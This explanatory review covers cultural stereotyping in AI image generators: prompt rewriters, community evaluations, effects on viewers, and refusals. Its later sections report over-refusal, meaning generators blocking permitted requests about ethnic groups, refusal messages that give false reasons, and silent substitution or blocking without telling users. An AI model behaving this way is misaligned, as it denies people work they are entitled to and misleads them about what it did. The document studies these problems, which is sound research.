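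Some of the words may come from OpenAI's instruction to DALL·E 3's rewriter to specify people's descent, which was meant to make images more diverse. DALL·E 3's ten most distinctive words for China include the names of six of the country's ethnic groups (Han, Uighur, Hui, Zhuang, Manchu and Tibetan), and its list for Cameroon includes "fulani" and "bantu". The other two systems' lists for these countries name no ethnic groups. The rewriter probably added the names because of OpenAI's instruction.

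### Finland, Switzerland and the meaning of a high score

The places with the highest flattening scores are rich and European, although the paper is about the treatment of non-Western cultures. This is partly due to how the score is calculated. Urman and colleagues say that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening, and that they chose the ordinary average because it penalises an imbalance between the two. But an ordinary average lets a high value for one offset a low value for the other. The Swiss and Finnish prompts score highly because a few words appear nearly everywhere, even though distinctive words make up only 15% to 22% of the vocabulary.

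In the invented Swiss example, a geometric mean would give √(0.18 × 0.85) ≈ 0.39. A place with 0.40 on both measures would score 0.40 by either method, so it would rank below Switzerland with the published formula and slightly above it with the geometric mean. The choice of formula is debatable, and it affects the ranking of places but not the word lists.

The score also doesn't measure harm. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), Swiss evaluators described stereotyped pictures of Switzerland as an idealised view that the country itself promotes, partly to attract tourists, while Ugandan evaluators feared that stereotypes could damage tourism to Uganda. Adding "chalet" to every prompt about Switzerland is tiresome for the Swiss, but doing the same with "desert" for Saudi Arabia does more to suggest that the country has no modern society.

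GPT-Image-1.5's rewriter returned 52.6% of its prompts in languages other than English, and the researchers had to translate them back, which added noise. The rewriter's ten most distinctive words for Finland include "henkil", a fragment of the Finnish word for "person", and its list for China includes "information", "main" and "see". These words can raise a flattening score even though they aren't stereotypes.

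None of the 31 combinations covers an Indigenous people. The word lists for Finland and Sweden don't mention the Sámi, who live in both countries. The only references to Indigenous Australians are "aboriginal" and "boomerang" in DALL·E 3's list, which also includes the kangaroo and the koala.

### Do the added words change the pictures?

A stereotype in the rewritten prompt doesn't prove that the rewriter caused the one in the picture, because the image model might have drawn the same stereotype from the original prompt. Switching the rewriter off would test this directly, but DALL·E 3 users couldn't do that. For the experiment in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), researchers had to rely on a hidden message asking GPT-4 to leave prompts unchanged.

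Urman and colleagues instead used two open image models that have no rewriter, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. They gave each model the original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's rewritten versions, kept all other settings the same, and had a vision model describe every picture. They limited the main test to English prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, because the language of a prompt also affects the pictures.

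Pictures from rewritten prompts were further from the no-place baseline in all four countries with Flux, and in all but India with SDXL. The descriptions show what the rewriter had added:

| Country and model | Word in the description | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Flux | "union" (as in Union Jack) | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| UK, SDXL | "union" | 2.2% | 18.2% |
| UK, Flux | "rain" | 0.0% | 8.8% |
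| Australia, Flux | "desert" | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| India, Flux | "kurta" (a long shirt) | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| US, Flux | "suburban" | 1.8% | 12.9% |

Both columns used the same image model and settings, so the rewritten text caused the difference. Flattening also rose for the United Kingdom, by 52% with Flux and 34% with SDXL, but by no more than 7% for the United States. The figures behind these percentages are the sum of prevalence and spread rather than half that sum, so they aren't comparable with the scores for the commercial systems.

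The result is less clear for India. Flux already drew bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts, and the rewritten prompts added marigolds, the Taj Mahal and rangoli (patterns drawn on the ground in coloured powder). With SDXL, the word "unpaved" appeared in the descriptions of 6.7% of the original Indian pictures and none of the rewritten ones, and "barefoot" was distinctive only of the originals. The rewriter seems to have replaced some signs of poverty with festival scenes, which many Indians might prefer, although they're still a stereotype.

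The four countries also leave out most of the places that the rewriters marked or flattened heavily. A smaller test on Switzerland compared translated prompts, English prompts and rewritten English prompts. Rewriting still changed the pictures, adding fondue and lederhosen, although lederhosen are more Bavarian and Austrian than Swiss. This test is weaker because the researchers kept pictures that didn't show what the prompt asked for. Nobody has run either test for Egypt, Mexico or Saudi Arabia.

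Across all 31 combinations, 33–46% of the words that distinguished a system's pictures also distinguished its rewritten prompts. The rest must have come from the image model or from the software that described the pictures. Removing stereotyped words from the prompts would help, but probably wouldn't remove most of the stereotyped content.

### The word "traditional"

Alsudais's study of attire deals more directly with the costumes that worry the people depicted. DALL·E 3 drew traditional clothing in 31.1% of its pictures and Gemini 3 Pro Preview in 25.7%. The rate was 70.4% for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% for South Asia. In the pictures of jogging and football, 15.9% of the groups included someone in clothes unsuitable for sport.

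DALL·E 3's interface also returned its rewritten prompts. The word "traditional" appeared in 50.3% of the rewritten prompts whose images Alsudais labelled as showing traditional clothing, and in 16.6% of the others. DALL·E 3 rewrote the request for a Saudi couple cooking at home to describe a couple "wearing traditional Saudi Arabian attire" and preparing a traditional dish in a kitchen with geometric patterns.

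DALL·E 3 made 1,030 pictures, of which 320 showed traditional clothing. Given these percentages, about 161 of those 320 and 118 of the other 710 had "traditional" in their prompts. Pictures showed traditional clothing about 58% of the time when the rewriter used the word (161 of 279) and about 21% of the time when it didn't (159 of 751). About half of the traditional outfits appeared without the word.

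The activity explains some of the link between the word "traditional" and traditional dress. The rewriter added the word to 88.5% of the cooking prompts, 31.5% of those about drinking coffee and only 1.0% of those about working on a laptop. In a cooking prompt it may describe the food, and people in cooking pictures may wear traditional dress for other reasons. Alsudais compared the prompts after the fact and didn't send the same request with and without the word, so the study, unlike WORLDVIEW's test, can't separate these causes.

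One rewritten football prompt asked for players "dressed appropriately for the sport, while also reflecting their cultural context". Alsudais labelled the resulting picture both traditional and impractical. The image model had reflected the cultural context at the expense of suitable sportswear.

The software that developers use to check pictures against prompts may reinforce this. Alsudais had three models, including GPT-4.1 mini, score how well each picture matched its prompt. When the prompt named a country, all three gave higher average scores to pictures with traditional clothing, although no prompt had mentioned clothes. When the country was removed, two of the models gave those pictures lower average scores than the others. A company that used such scores to improve its rewriter could end up training it to add traditional clothing more often.

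### Rewriting that knows more

Looking up facts first could improve rewriting. Wan and colleagues had a language model consult Wikipedia about who took part in an event and add its findings to the diversity instruction. DALL·E 3's accuracy rose from about 56.5% to 68.5% or 69.5%, depending on the instruction's wording, compared with 64.9% for requests without a diversity instruction. The improvement is partly circular, because the test's correct answers also came from Wikipedia. The method would also help less with a Diné kitchen in 2026, since encyclopaedias say more about peoples' history than about their homes today.

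A rewriter also has to recognise which stereotype a prompt is likely to trigger. *IMPLICIT-Bench* tests this with 1,831 scenes for which the image model Qwen-Image tends to draw a known stereotype. Rewriting the prompt or adjusting its encoded form improved a combined score for bias and accuracy by up to 9.5 points when the method was given the relevant stereotype, but by at most 2.9 points when it had to find the stereotype in a database.

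Even if a rewriter adds "gas stove" to a prompt, the image generator may still draw an open fire. In the scenes where Qwen-Image's default was strongest, it followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite, and it drew the stereotype anyway for 31% of the latter. These rates are higher than a typical user would see, because the researchers chose scenes where they already knew of a bias.

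Another option is to ask the user how to interpret the prompt. In *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 29 people use four interfaces to make collages of ten pictures of a human subject. One interface silently rewrote prompts using a leaked instruction, said to be OpenAI's, to specify each person's descent and gender. Another searched Wikipedia for disputes about the subject and offered several interpretations, with a reason for each, before generating any images.

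Participants gave diversity as a reason for choosing a picture 48% of the time with the interface that explained its interpretations, and 28% of the time with silent rewriting. They tended to reject the silently diversified pictures as inauthentic or historically wrong. The study measured how much people reflected on their choices and did not measure the pictures' accuracy. GPT-4o wrote the interpretations, so they could also contain stereotypes, but users could read them and choose another. ChatGPT's users in 2023 saw a finished picture, and many did not know that GPT-4 had rewritten their request.

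## What depicted communities say, and what the images do to viewers

A high similarity score doesn't make a set of pictures a caricature, as the white robes in the Sudanese pictures showed, because cosine similarity compares the pictures with each other and not with how people live. A low score doesn't show that the pictures are accurate either. A generator would score low if it dressed Māori people in Hawaiian clothing in one picture, Samoan in the next and Fijian in a third, yet Ghosh and colleagues took low scores as a sign of suitable clothing in their test of 16 countries. Scoring each picture against the word "Māori" doesn't solve the problem, since the scoring model learned the word from captions that may contain the stereotype.

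Judging whether a picture is a caricature requires knowing what the people in it actually wear, eat and do. In a community-centred evaluation, members of the depicted group judge the images and help set the criteria. Most of these studies are small, and they give better evidence of what kinds of error exist and why people mind them than of how often the errors occur.

### Errors that outsiders miss

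*AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of this kind in South Asia. The researchers, who worked at Google, recruited 36 people with knowledge of Pakistan (15), India (13) or Bangladesh (8). Seventeen were academics, and nine worked in museums, the arts or similar fields. Each took part in two 90-minute focus groups with people from the same country. Participants first discussed good and bad portrayals of their cultures and then suggested prompts. In the second session, each judged four pictures per prompt for four or five prompts. The pictures came from DALL·E, Stable Diffusion and two Google models, Imagen and Parti.

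Some pictures missed the subject altogether. For "Heer Ranjha", a love story from rural Punjab, DALL·E left out the woman, Heer, and drew only a man who looked like a north Indian monarch, though Ranjha comes from a farming family. Participants also noticed that the generators could easily imitate Monet but not the Pakistani painter Sadequain or the Bengali artist and poet Tagore.

Other pictures put one culture in place of another. Pictures for Bangladesh's Language Day contained Hindi writing. The day commemorates people who died in 1952 demanding recognition for Bengali, so this is a serious error, but a viewer who reads neither language would see only decorative lettering. Participants from Pakistan and Bangladesh complained that India stood in for the whole region, a point the Indian groups made less forcefully. In the Indian groups, a Dalit academic noticed that the prompt "A Dalit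 family celebrating Diwali in their house" had produced an upper-caste celebration. Sharing a nationality with the people in a picture therefore doesn't qualify someone to judge everything in it.

The third kind of failure was repeating familiar stereotypes. A Pakistani participant had hoped to see markets, frescoes and old woodwork in pictures of people spending their day in Peshawar, but the pictures showed a dusty street and a few rickshaws. An Indian participant objected to pictures of dirty Adivasi villages, because real ones are often poor but very clean.

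Participants disagreed about whether it would be good for generators to depict their cultures better. When a generator failed to produce a print in the kalamkari style, a traditional form of Indian textile art, one Indian participant argued that easy copying would push the people who practise such crafts further into obscurity. A Pakistani participant wondered whether it would be better to opt out of these systems altogether. Artists may therefore be better off when a generator fails to recognise their culture, even if researchers count that as a flaw.

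Qadri and colleagues chose which pictures to show, and four pictures per prompt are too few to estimate rates. All participants spoke English, and the researchers suspect that most were urban and upper-class.

### Where "exoticism" comes from

For *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm while Representing Non-Western Cultures* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2024), 25 Indians from different regions met in five groups of five between October and December 2023. They suggested prompts, watched Stable Diffusion 2.1 produce four pictures for each, and could then ask for a follow-up to test their complaints.

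A prompt for a middle-class Indian family produced four couples in which every woman wore a saree, while many of the men wore Western clothes. Participants pointed out that middle-class women don't always wear sarees. They tried to remove the sarees by prompting for Indian people in Western attire, but the results were still mostly women in sarees.

Many middle-class Indian women wear sarees, but the participants objected to seeing one in every picture, even after asking for something else. The researchers thought existing lists of representational harms didn't describe this well, so they introduced the term "exoticism". Their 2025 study of 16 countries used thousands of pictures to test whether stereotyped details persist in the same way elsewhere.

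The groups also found that the images put details from one culture or subculture where they didn't belong. Stable Diffusion, for example, put breakfast dishes from different parts of India on one plate and gave classical dancers the wrong ornaments. The paper calls this cultural misappropriation, a slightly misleading name because appropriation usually means taking something from a culture, and these pictures simply mix things up.

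### Looking for oneself among fifty pictures

In *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan compared a similarity score with people's judgments of 50 pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.1 had made of "a person". Each of 133 online participants chose 20 of the pictures and arranged them in rows, with those closest to their expectations at the top. The researchers also calculated how similar each picture was to the other 49, to find the most typical ones.

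If participants had chosen at random, each picture would have appeared in about 53 of the arrangements (133 × 20 / 50). Four of the five most typical pictures appeared only 31 to 39 times. The third most typical appeared 74 times, but 55 of those placements were in the two bottom rows. The picture that participants most often put in the top two rows ranked 40th out of 50 for typicality. Only 19 of the 133 participants put it there, so they also disagreed about what "a person" should look like.

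The researchers then interviewed 14 users, who looked at 50 pictures for each of two prompts that matched their own gender or nationality. A Venezuelan woman saw that eight of the 50 pictures of "a woman from Venezuela" were black squares, because the software had blocked them as too sexual. She was too angry to talk for the first few minutes. An Indian man from a city accepted that most of the pictures would show rural people, since most Indians live in rural areas, but he had expected one or two men like himself. A Bangladeshi woman found the pictures of Bangladeshi women fairly accurate, but she belongs to an Indigenous community and none of the 50 looked like her.

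The last two complaints are not equally strong evidence that the generator is skewed. More than a third of Indians live in towns and cities, so if Stable Diffusion drew Indians in their true proportions, the chance of getting 50 rural people in a row would be far below one in a million. The Indian man's absence is therefore good evidence of a skew, provided that he could tell city people from villagers by their clothes and surroundings. Bangladesh's census, by contrast, puts ethnic minorities at about 1% of the population, so a proportional generator would include none of them in a set of 50 about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61).

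Drawing people in proportion to the population would thus still leave the Bangladeshi woman's community out of most images. Users who want to see a small community have to name it, and even that may not work. A Rohingya man from Myanmar in a workshop for *Back to the Communities* had asked for images of Rohingya people on almost every AI platform. He said the faces and other details were very different from those of his people.

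### What counts as an attractive East Asian woman

For *Imagining the Far East* (2025), Lan, An and colleagues asked 20 Chinese, 9 Korean and 7 Japanese participants to generate images of "an attractive East Asian woman" with DALL·E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3. Participants wrote their own prompts and could try as many times as they liked. The 25 women and 11 men, whose average age was 23, made 675 images and explained what they thought of each.

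They were satisfied with 43.7% of the pictures. The share was 52.7% for Midjourney, 49.6% for DALL·E and only 14.4% for Stable Diffusion, and nobody was satisfied with their first picture. The researchers sorted the complaints into 18 kinds of perceived bias, in four patterns:

| Pattern | Complaints | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Westernisation | 144 | Heavy make-up, sharp cheekbones, broad toothy smiles |
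| Sexualisation and feminisation | 64 | Revealing clothes, doll-like skin, only young and thin women |
| Overused or misused cultural symbols | 63 | A kimono on a mother at the park, Chinese dress on a Japanese woman |
| Racial stereotype | 13 | Slanted eyes |

Half of the complaints were about an Asian woman made to look Western. Caricature in the usual sense, with slanted eyes or ancient costume, accounted for a minority.

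The task partly explains this, because it measures beauty ideals as well as accuracy. Participants tended to prefer fair skin, and several complained that a woman looked Thai or Southeast Asian, or that her skin was too dark. The researchers list tanned skin as a form of Westernisation. Many East Asian women do have tanned skin, so a generator trained on these answers would please the participants but leave out some of the women they live among.

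Eyes pose a similar problem. Participants complained about slanted eyes, though some acknowledged that some East Asians have them. The researchers count double eyelids among the Westernised features. In *Back to the Communities*, the youngest of three Korean evaluators also objected to double eyelids, because she thought they reinforced the pressure on Koreans to look a certain way. The other two, both aged 57, saw nothing demeaning in the same picture. No single kind of eye will satisfy everyone, but a generator could vary the eyes from picture to picture.

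### When members of a community disagree

*Back to the Communities* documents such disagreement most fully. For each of eight countries, three people from that country, one of them a member of the research team, rated 39 pictures made by Google's Gemini on subjects such as breakfast and birthday parties. They saw stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures and found about half of those demeaning. Ugandans found 60% of their pictures demeaning and Nigerians 3%. The Swiss found none demeaning, although they thought all of theirs were stereotyped.

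The table shows how far the three raters in each group agreed, averaged over seven questions, with the researchers' explanations. A score of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Group | Agreement | What may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 0.53 | All women in the same age range |
| Ireland | 0.42 | All women in the same age range |
| Switzerland | 0.29 | One German speaker, two French speakers |
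| South Korea | 0.01 | A younger woman and two people aged 57 |
| Nigeria | −0.06 | One woman living in Nigeria, two men living abroad |

With three people per group, these explanations are guesses, but the Swiss one is convincing. The German-speaking rater gave low marks to pictures with lederhosen, which they recognised as Bavarian, and the French speakers didn't notice the mistake. In an average of the three scores, the only informed judgment would have looked like an outlier. By contrast, all three Irish raters could see that Gemini repeatedly showed people with pints of Guinness. Those who lived abroad minded more, since the pictures reminded them of remarks they had heard from foreigners.

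Not everyone thought the pictures were harmful. In the workshops that preceded the ratings, 34 people from many countries discussed a "standard breakfast", which Gemini almost always drew as bacon and eggs. Most found this a problem, but some thought a vague request needs some default, as long as it isn't always a Western one. They also compared pictures of children using technology, who seemed to be exploring a museum when no place was specified but sat in orderly rows when the place was a Congolese village. A South African woman thought the village picture reflected daily life in rural Africa. A British woman thought the contrast sent a message, and participants compared such pictures to those that aid agencies have long distributed.

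The organisers had planned to turn the workshops into a checklist for testing generators. Participants with a background in cultural studies warned them against a universal test, and others said pictures felt "off" in ways they couldn't explain. The organisers dropped the checklist and kept the group discussions. Group discussions are harder to scale than a checklist, and the numbers above depend heavily on who took part. Gemini may also have affected them by sometimes returning unusually similar pictures to different users. The researchers suspect it was reusing parts of recent results to save computing power.

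### What six pictures do to a viewer's estimates

The Venezuelan woman reports a harm first-hand when she says the pictures made her angry, but a Ugandan evaluator's prediction that pictures of grass huts will put off tourists would have to be tested in an experiment.

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, ran four such experiments. They first measured how alike the faces within a racial group look. They had Stable Diffusion XL make 1,000 pictures for each of six groups and calculated each face's average cosine similarity to the others in its group. White faces were the least alike. Middle Eastern faces were the most alike, averaging 0.61, and Latin American faces averaged 0.54. After the researchers retrained the model on varied photographs from Flickr, these averages fell to 0.41 and 0.39.

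Some of the original gap may come from the measuring tool. The network that converts faces into numbers was trained on photographs of celebrities, and if most of them were white, it may be better at telling white faces apart. Running the same measurement on photographs of real people would show how much this matters, but the paper doesn't report doing so. The drop in the gap after retraining is more reliable, because the same network measured both sets.

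The participants in the experiments were US residents whose first language was English. They each looked at six pictures, described the person in every picture, and then estimated a percentage.

| Subject of the pictures | Stereotyped set | Varied set | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefs, dietitians or journalists | All white | One person from each of six racial groups | What share of them in the US are white? |
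| Accountants, mathematicians or tailors | All men | Three men and three women | What share of them in the US are men? |
| Middle Eastern men | All bearded | Different amounts of facial hair | What share have beards? |
| Middle Eastern women | All with covered heads | Three with covered heads | What share cover their heads? |

A further 135 people answered each question without seeing any pictures. Compared with their answers, the varied set moved estimates away from the stereotype in all four experiments. The stereotyped set moved estimates towards the stereotype in three experiments and had no significant effect in the first.

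The researchers told some participants that the pictures were AI-generated and others that an artist had made them, and found no significant difference. They planned for enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation), so they could have missed a small effect of the label. Still, the result suggests that an "AI-generated" label won't stop viewers from learning a stereotype.

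These experiments show that pictures can change what people say a few minutes later. Participants may have treated the six pictures as a hint about the answer, and the researchers didn't ask them again a week later. The paper also describes any move away from the stereotype as a reduction in bias, whether or not it brings people closer to the truth. The share of women who cover their heads differs greatly between Iran, where the law requires it, and Lebanon, so there is no obvious reason to treat a set of pictures with half the women covered as the right one.

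In a second experiment, participants chose a person instead of giving a percentage. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes showing one group 100 Stable Diffusion 2.1 pictures of financial managers, 85 of them white men, and a control group abstract fractal patterns. Participants also saw photographs of six real people (a man and a woman from each of three groups, white, Asian and Black) and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. Those who had seen the generated managers picked the white man more often afterwards. This result is harder to explain as a hint, because the photographs showed different people from the generated pictures, but the experiment concerned an occupation and not a culture.

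Both experiments measure what viewers believe about other people. AlDahoul and colleagues also suggest, based on older psychological theories, that stereotyped pictures could lower the self-esteem of the people depicted or discourage them from some careers, but they did not test this.

### Mascots, and the effect of absence

The closest evidence about the people depicted comes from research on Native American mascots, which predates image generators. *Of Warrior Chiefs and Indian Princesses* (Fryberg, Markus and colleagues, 2008) reports four studies, three with high-school students and one with college students, in which Native American students saw images such as Disney's Pocahontas and Chief Wahoo, the grinning red-faced logo of Cleveland's baseball team. The samples ranged from a few dozen to fewer than 200 students.

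In the first study, the students mostly associated the images with positive things. In the others, students who had seen such images reported lower self-esteem, a lower opinion of their community, and fewer hopes of future achievement. The researchers' explanation is that the images remind Native Americans how few ways other people have of seeing them.

If students can have positive associations with an image and still feel worse about themselves after seeing it, then community studies that ask people whether a picture offends them won't detect all of its effects. Opinion polls on mascots have also given very different results. In 2016, The Washington Post polled about 500 Native Americans about the name of the Washington Redskins football team, and nine in ten said it didn't bother them. Fryberg, Eason and colleagues (2021) surveyed about 1,000 and found that roughly half were offended,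 with more opposition among people who identified strongly as Native American.

Nobody seems to have repeated the self-esteem studies with generated pictures, so it is uncertain how far the mascot results apply to them. A team logo is a cartoon that students have seen for years on caps and televisions, whereas a generated picture of a man in a headdress may look like a photograph and be seen only once. The Pocahontas image is a closer match because it also shows a costumed figure in a romantic landscape.

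Fryberg's work also applies to pictures that leave Native Americans out. *The Psychology of Invisibility* (Fryberg and Townsend, 2008) distinguishes absolute invisibility, in which a group doesn't appear at all, from relative invisibility, in which it appears only in a few stereotyped forms. By this account, showing Native Americans only in headdresses also makes them invisible, because viewers never see a Native dentist or teenager. *Frozen in Time* (Leavitt, Covarrubias and colleagues, 2015) found that more than nine in ten image search results for "Native American" and "American Indian" were historical pictures.

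Covarrubias and Fryberg (2015) found that Native American middle-school students who learned about Native American role models reported a stronger sense of belonging at school than students who had role models of another or unclear ethnicity, or none. The comparison with the last group is the most relevant to a designer thinking of leaving people out. It suggests that leaving them out means missing a benefit, but it doesn't show that doing so causes harm, because the students with no role model were the baseline. An experiment that compared a stereotyped figure, a contemporary one and an empty scene could distinguish a missed benefit from harm.

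## Refusing the request or leaving people out

A company that can't get its image generator to draw a people fairly can stop it from drawing them. The system can refuse the request. It can also use silent substitution, which means drawing something else without telling the user. For example, it might draw farmers of no particular origin when the user asked for Indigenous farmers. A third option is to omit the people and keep the rest of the scene.

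A refusal annoys users, but they can see it and complain. If the generator leaves people out instead, users may not notice, and someone who later comes across a picture of an empty valley can't tell whether anyone asked for people in it.

### Complaints about missing people

In *Feedback on AI Policy*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that DALL·E wouldn't draw a scene in the style of Mexican muralism, the public painting of the 1920s to 1940s in which Indigenous farmers often appeared. The user reworded the request several times, stressing historical accuracy and respect, but DALL·E kept refusing. The user concluded that OpenAI's rules stop Indigenous people from depicting their own communities. Someone else replied that they were struggling to depict their ancestors, but didn't say whether DALL·E had refused or drawn them badly.

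These are two people's experiences, and they don't show why DALL·E refused. A complete ban on depicting Indigenous people is unlikely, since the Norwegian broadcaster NRK did get pictures of Sámi people from DALL·E, though it drew them with horns. The art style may have caused the refusal. OpenAI's later GPT-4o generator refuses to imitate living artists, and a broader version of such a rule could also block the style of a movement whose painters are dead.

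Meta's image generator appeared to block prompts for several ethnic groups for a short time in April 2024. A reporter had found that the tool in Instagram made both people Asian for the prompt "Asian man and white wife", and had asked Meta for comment. The Verge's *AI-generated Asians were briefly unavailable on Instagram* (2024) reports that the next day, prompts as simple as "Asian man in suit" and "Asian woman smiling" produced only an error message saying to try again later. A colleague got the same result, and prompts for a Latino man and an African American man also failed. Forty minutes later the simple prompts worked again. Meta never explained the errors, and the article doesn't mention a comparison prompt such as "white man in suit", so a general fault is possible.

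### What refusals cost

In ChatGPT, a refusal can come from the chat model, which may decline to start a picture, or from filters that check the prompt and the finished image. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o image generation in March 2025, it measured what the chat model's refusals added. It scored how often the system avoided output that broke the company's rules and how often it avoided over-refusal, or refusing requests the rules allow.

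| Test prompts | Safe output: filters only | Safe output: chat model can also refuse | No over-refusal: filters only | No over-refusal: chat model can also refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers' attempts to break the rules | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Machine-written attempts | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Prompts that reflect real use | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On the outside testers' prompts, chat-model refusals improved the safety score by 1.6 points and worsened the over-refusal score by 8.5. If both scores cover the same number of prompts, which OpenAI doesn't state, these refusals wrongly blocked about five requests for every unsafe result they prevented. On the realistic prompts, both scores changed by only 0.3 points. Over-refusal therefore mostly affected requests that resembled attempts to break the rules.

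OpenAI didn't split these scores by the group in the picture, so a serious problem for a small group might not show up in them. Suppose one permitted request in 500 asked for Indigenous people, and the system refused all of those but no others. It would still score 0.998.

Other generators have the same trade-off. *OVERT* (2025) tested a range of models with 4,600 harmless prompts that sound risky and 1,785 harmful ones. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

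In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) looked at which people the filters remove. They gave five generators, including DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, 161 prompts about subjects that can carry a social stigma, and the systems blocked 24% of the 805 attempts. Every system except Midjourney rejected "a breastfeeding baby", while all five accepted "a mafia boss". The prompts about nudity in art covered Indian sculpture and Australian rock art as well as European painting, and all five systems rejected any prompt with the word "nude".

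Riccio and two colleagues argue that the absence of certain kinds of people is a bias. *Artists' Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, a later paper by de Groote and Riccio, calls such gaps "invisibility biases". However, the 2024 audit found most of them in pictures of bodies, illness, reproduction and nudity. The systems rarely or never blocked its 20 prompts about ethnicity and religion. This is some evidence that they did not routinely refuse to draw ethnic groups in 2024, although the researchers tried each prompt only once per system.

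### Do refusals depend on the group?

The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) calls it "censorship bias" when filters suppress or alter pictures of certain identities or cultural markers. Three studies from autumn 2026 provide evidence on whether generators have this bias, but none tested prompts about Indigenous peoples.

While collecting data for *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman and colleagues found that almost all of DALL·E 3's refusals were for political prompts, such as "an opposition politician". The refusal rate for these prompts was 72% for China, 66% for Taiwan, 52% for Ukraine in Ukrainian and 50% for Russia, but below 17% for each of the four English-speaking contexts. These rates presumably count individual pictures, because the researchers requested five per prompt and 72% of the 20 political prompts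 per place is not a whole number.

Urman and colleagues describe the heavily blocked places as non-Western, authoritarian or both. That description fits China and Russia better than Taiwan or Ukraine, and the lightly blocked English-speaking group includes India. The four places with the highest block rates are all involved in territorial disputes, so the filter may have been reacting to political tension. The pattern also didn't last, as GPT-Image-1.5 refused at most 20% of prompts on any subject, with no major difference between places, and Google's Imagen 4 refused none.

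Refusals also hindered *IMPLICIT-Bench*, which tests whether generators draw known stereotypes. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 44.0% of the prompts about race, 29.9% of those about religion and 19.0% of those about professions. GPT Image 2 failed to return a picture for only 0.3% of all prompts. Nano Banana 2 rejected the prompts "Bangladesh's social environment toward women" and "Brahmin people in a general social perception" all three times.

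The researchers suspect that Nano Banana 2 rejects prompts that name a group and ask for a description of it. But it also rejected a prompt about a bartender "being described after taking a customer's order", which names no ethnic group. All three prompts read more like essay titles than descriptions of a picture. In the chat version, Nano Banana 2 answered some prompts about race and religion with text, so it may have misinterpreted the prompts. A prompt such as "a Brahmin family having dinner" could produce quite different results.

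The missing pictures, whatever their cause, affect comparisons between models. Nano Banana 2 had the lowest average stereotype score of the four generators tested, at 3.16 out of 5, compared with 3.49 for GPT Image 2. Its average covers only the prompts it answered, so refusing difficult prompts can make a generator look less stereotyped.

The most direct comparison of ethnic groups is in *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026). The researchers asked two models to edit 1,002 AI-generated faces to make each person look Hispanic, Black, white or Asian, and either gay or straight. They made 8,016 requests per model and counted a request as refused if it failed five times.

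OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini refused about 24% of the requests. It refused more often when the prompt included "Asian" or "Hispanic" than when it included "Black" or "white", and more often for "gay" than for "straight". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused only five requests. Because every prompt also included a sexual orientation, the results don't show how often either model would refuse a request that mentioned ethnicity alone.

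OpenAI's model sometimes refused a request and then accepted an identical one, so individual complaints are hard to interpret. If a system refused a request half the time at random, one in eight people who tried three times would get three refusals in a row and might reasonably conclude that the company had banned the subject.

A filter can also treat groups differently without any rule that mentions them. For example, a filter blacked out Stable Diffusion's pictures of Venezuelan women as too sexual. The same could happen to pictures of Māori women. One of the ten artists in the study by de Groote and Riccio found that the word "Maori" led Stable Diffusion 3 to draw bare shoulders and outfits that barely covered the body. A sexual-content filter applied equally to everyone would remove those pictures more often than pictures of women in office clothes. Loosening the filter would let the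 pictures through with the same outfits, so it would be better to fix the image model.

### When the user can't see the change

Refusal messages don't always give the real reason. Around the time Google stopped Gemini from drawing people, in February 2024, journalists asked four chatbots for pictures of people of different races. Fox Business' *Racial bias in artificial intelligence* reports that Gemini declined to draw a white family, citing a policy against generating images of people, then produced Black, Asian and Hispanic families. Meta AI responded that it couldn't generate images at all, then generated some. The test was informal and chatbots vary from one try to the next, but even one such contradiction shows that a refusal message can mislead users about what the system can do.

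Image generators sometimes block pictures without telling the user. In the audit by Riccio and colleagues, DALL·E 3 in Microsoft's Bing sometimes returned fewer than the usual four pictures for prompts such as "a liberal president". A user would probably not have noticed that one was missing.

Efforts to refuse less can also cause silent substitution. *OVERT* found that rewriting harmless prompts so that generators would accept them often changed the prompts' meaning. OpenAI trained the slower mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 to turn requests that break its rules into acceptable ones. This is sensible when the user wants something dangerous, but a user who asks for a picture of a particular ceremony could get a generic festival instead.

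Tests for over-refusal would probably miss this kind of substitution. OpenAI's score depends on whether the system refuses a permitted request, and a generator that responds to "Indigenous farmers" with a picture of unidentifiable farmers hasn't refused. To catch the substitution, a tester would have to check whether each picture shows the people named in the prompt.

### Leaving people out on purpose

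The argument for omission is that having no image is better than having a caricature. Stable Diffusion XL drew Papua New Guineans shirtless and in face paint whatever they were doing, and AlDahoul and colleagues found that as few as six pictures can shift viewers' beliefs about a group. Someone who needs an illustration today can't retrain the model, but a picture of an empty kitchen in Port Moresby would at least not mislead viewers about how the cook dresses. Omission may also suit communities that restrict images of their members. Leaver and Srdarov withheld their generated pictures of Aboriginal families partly because the pictures might draw on images of people who had died.

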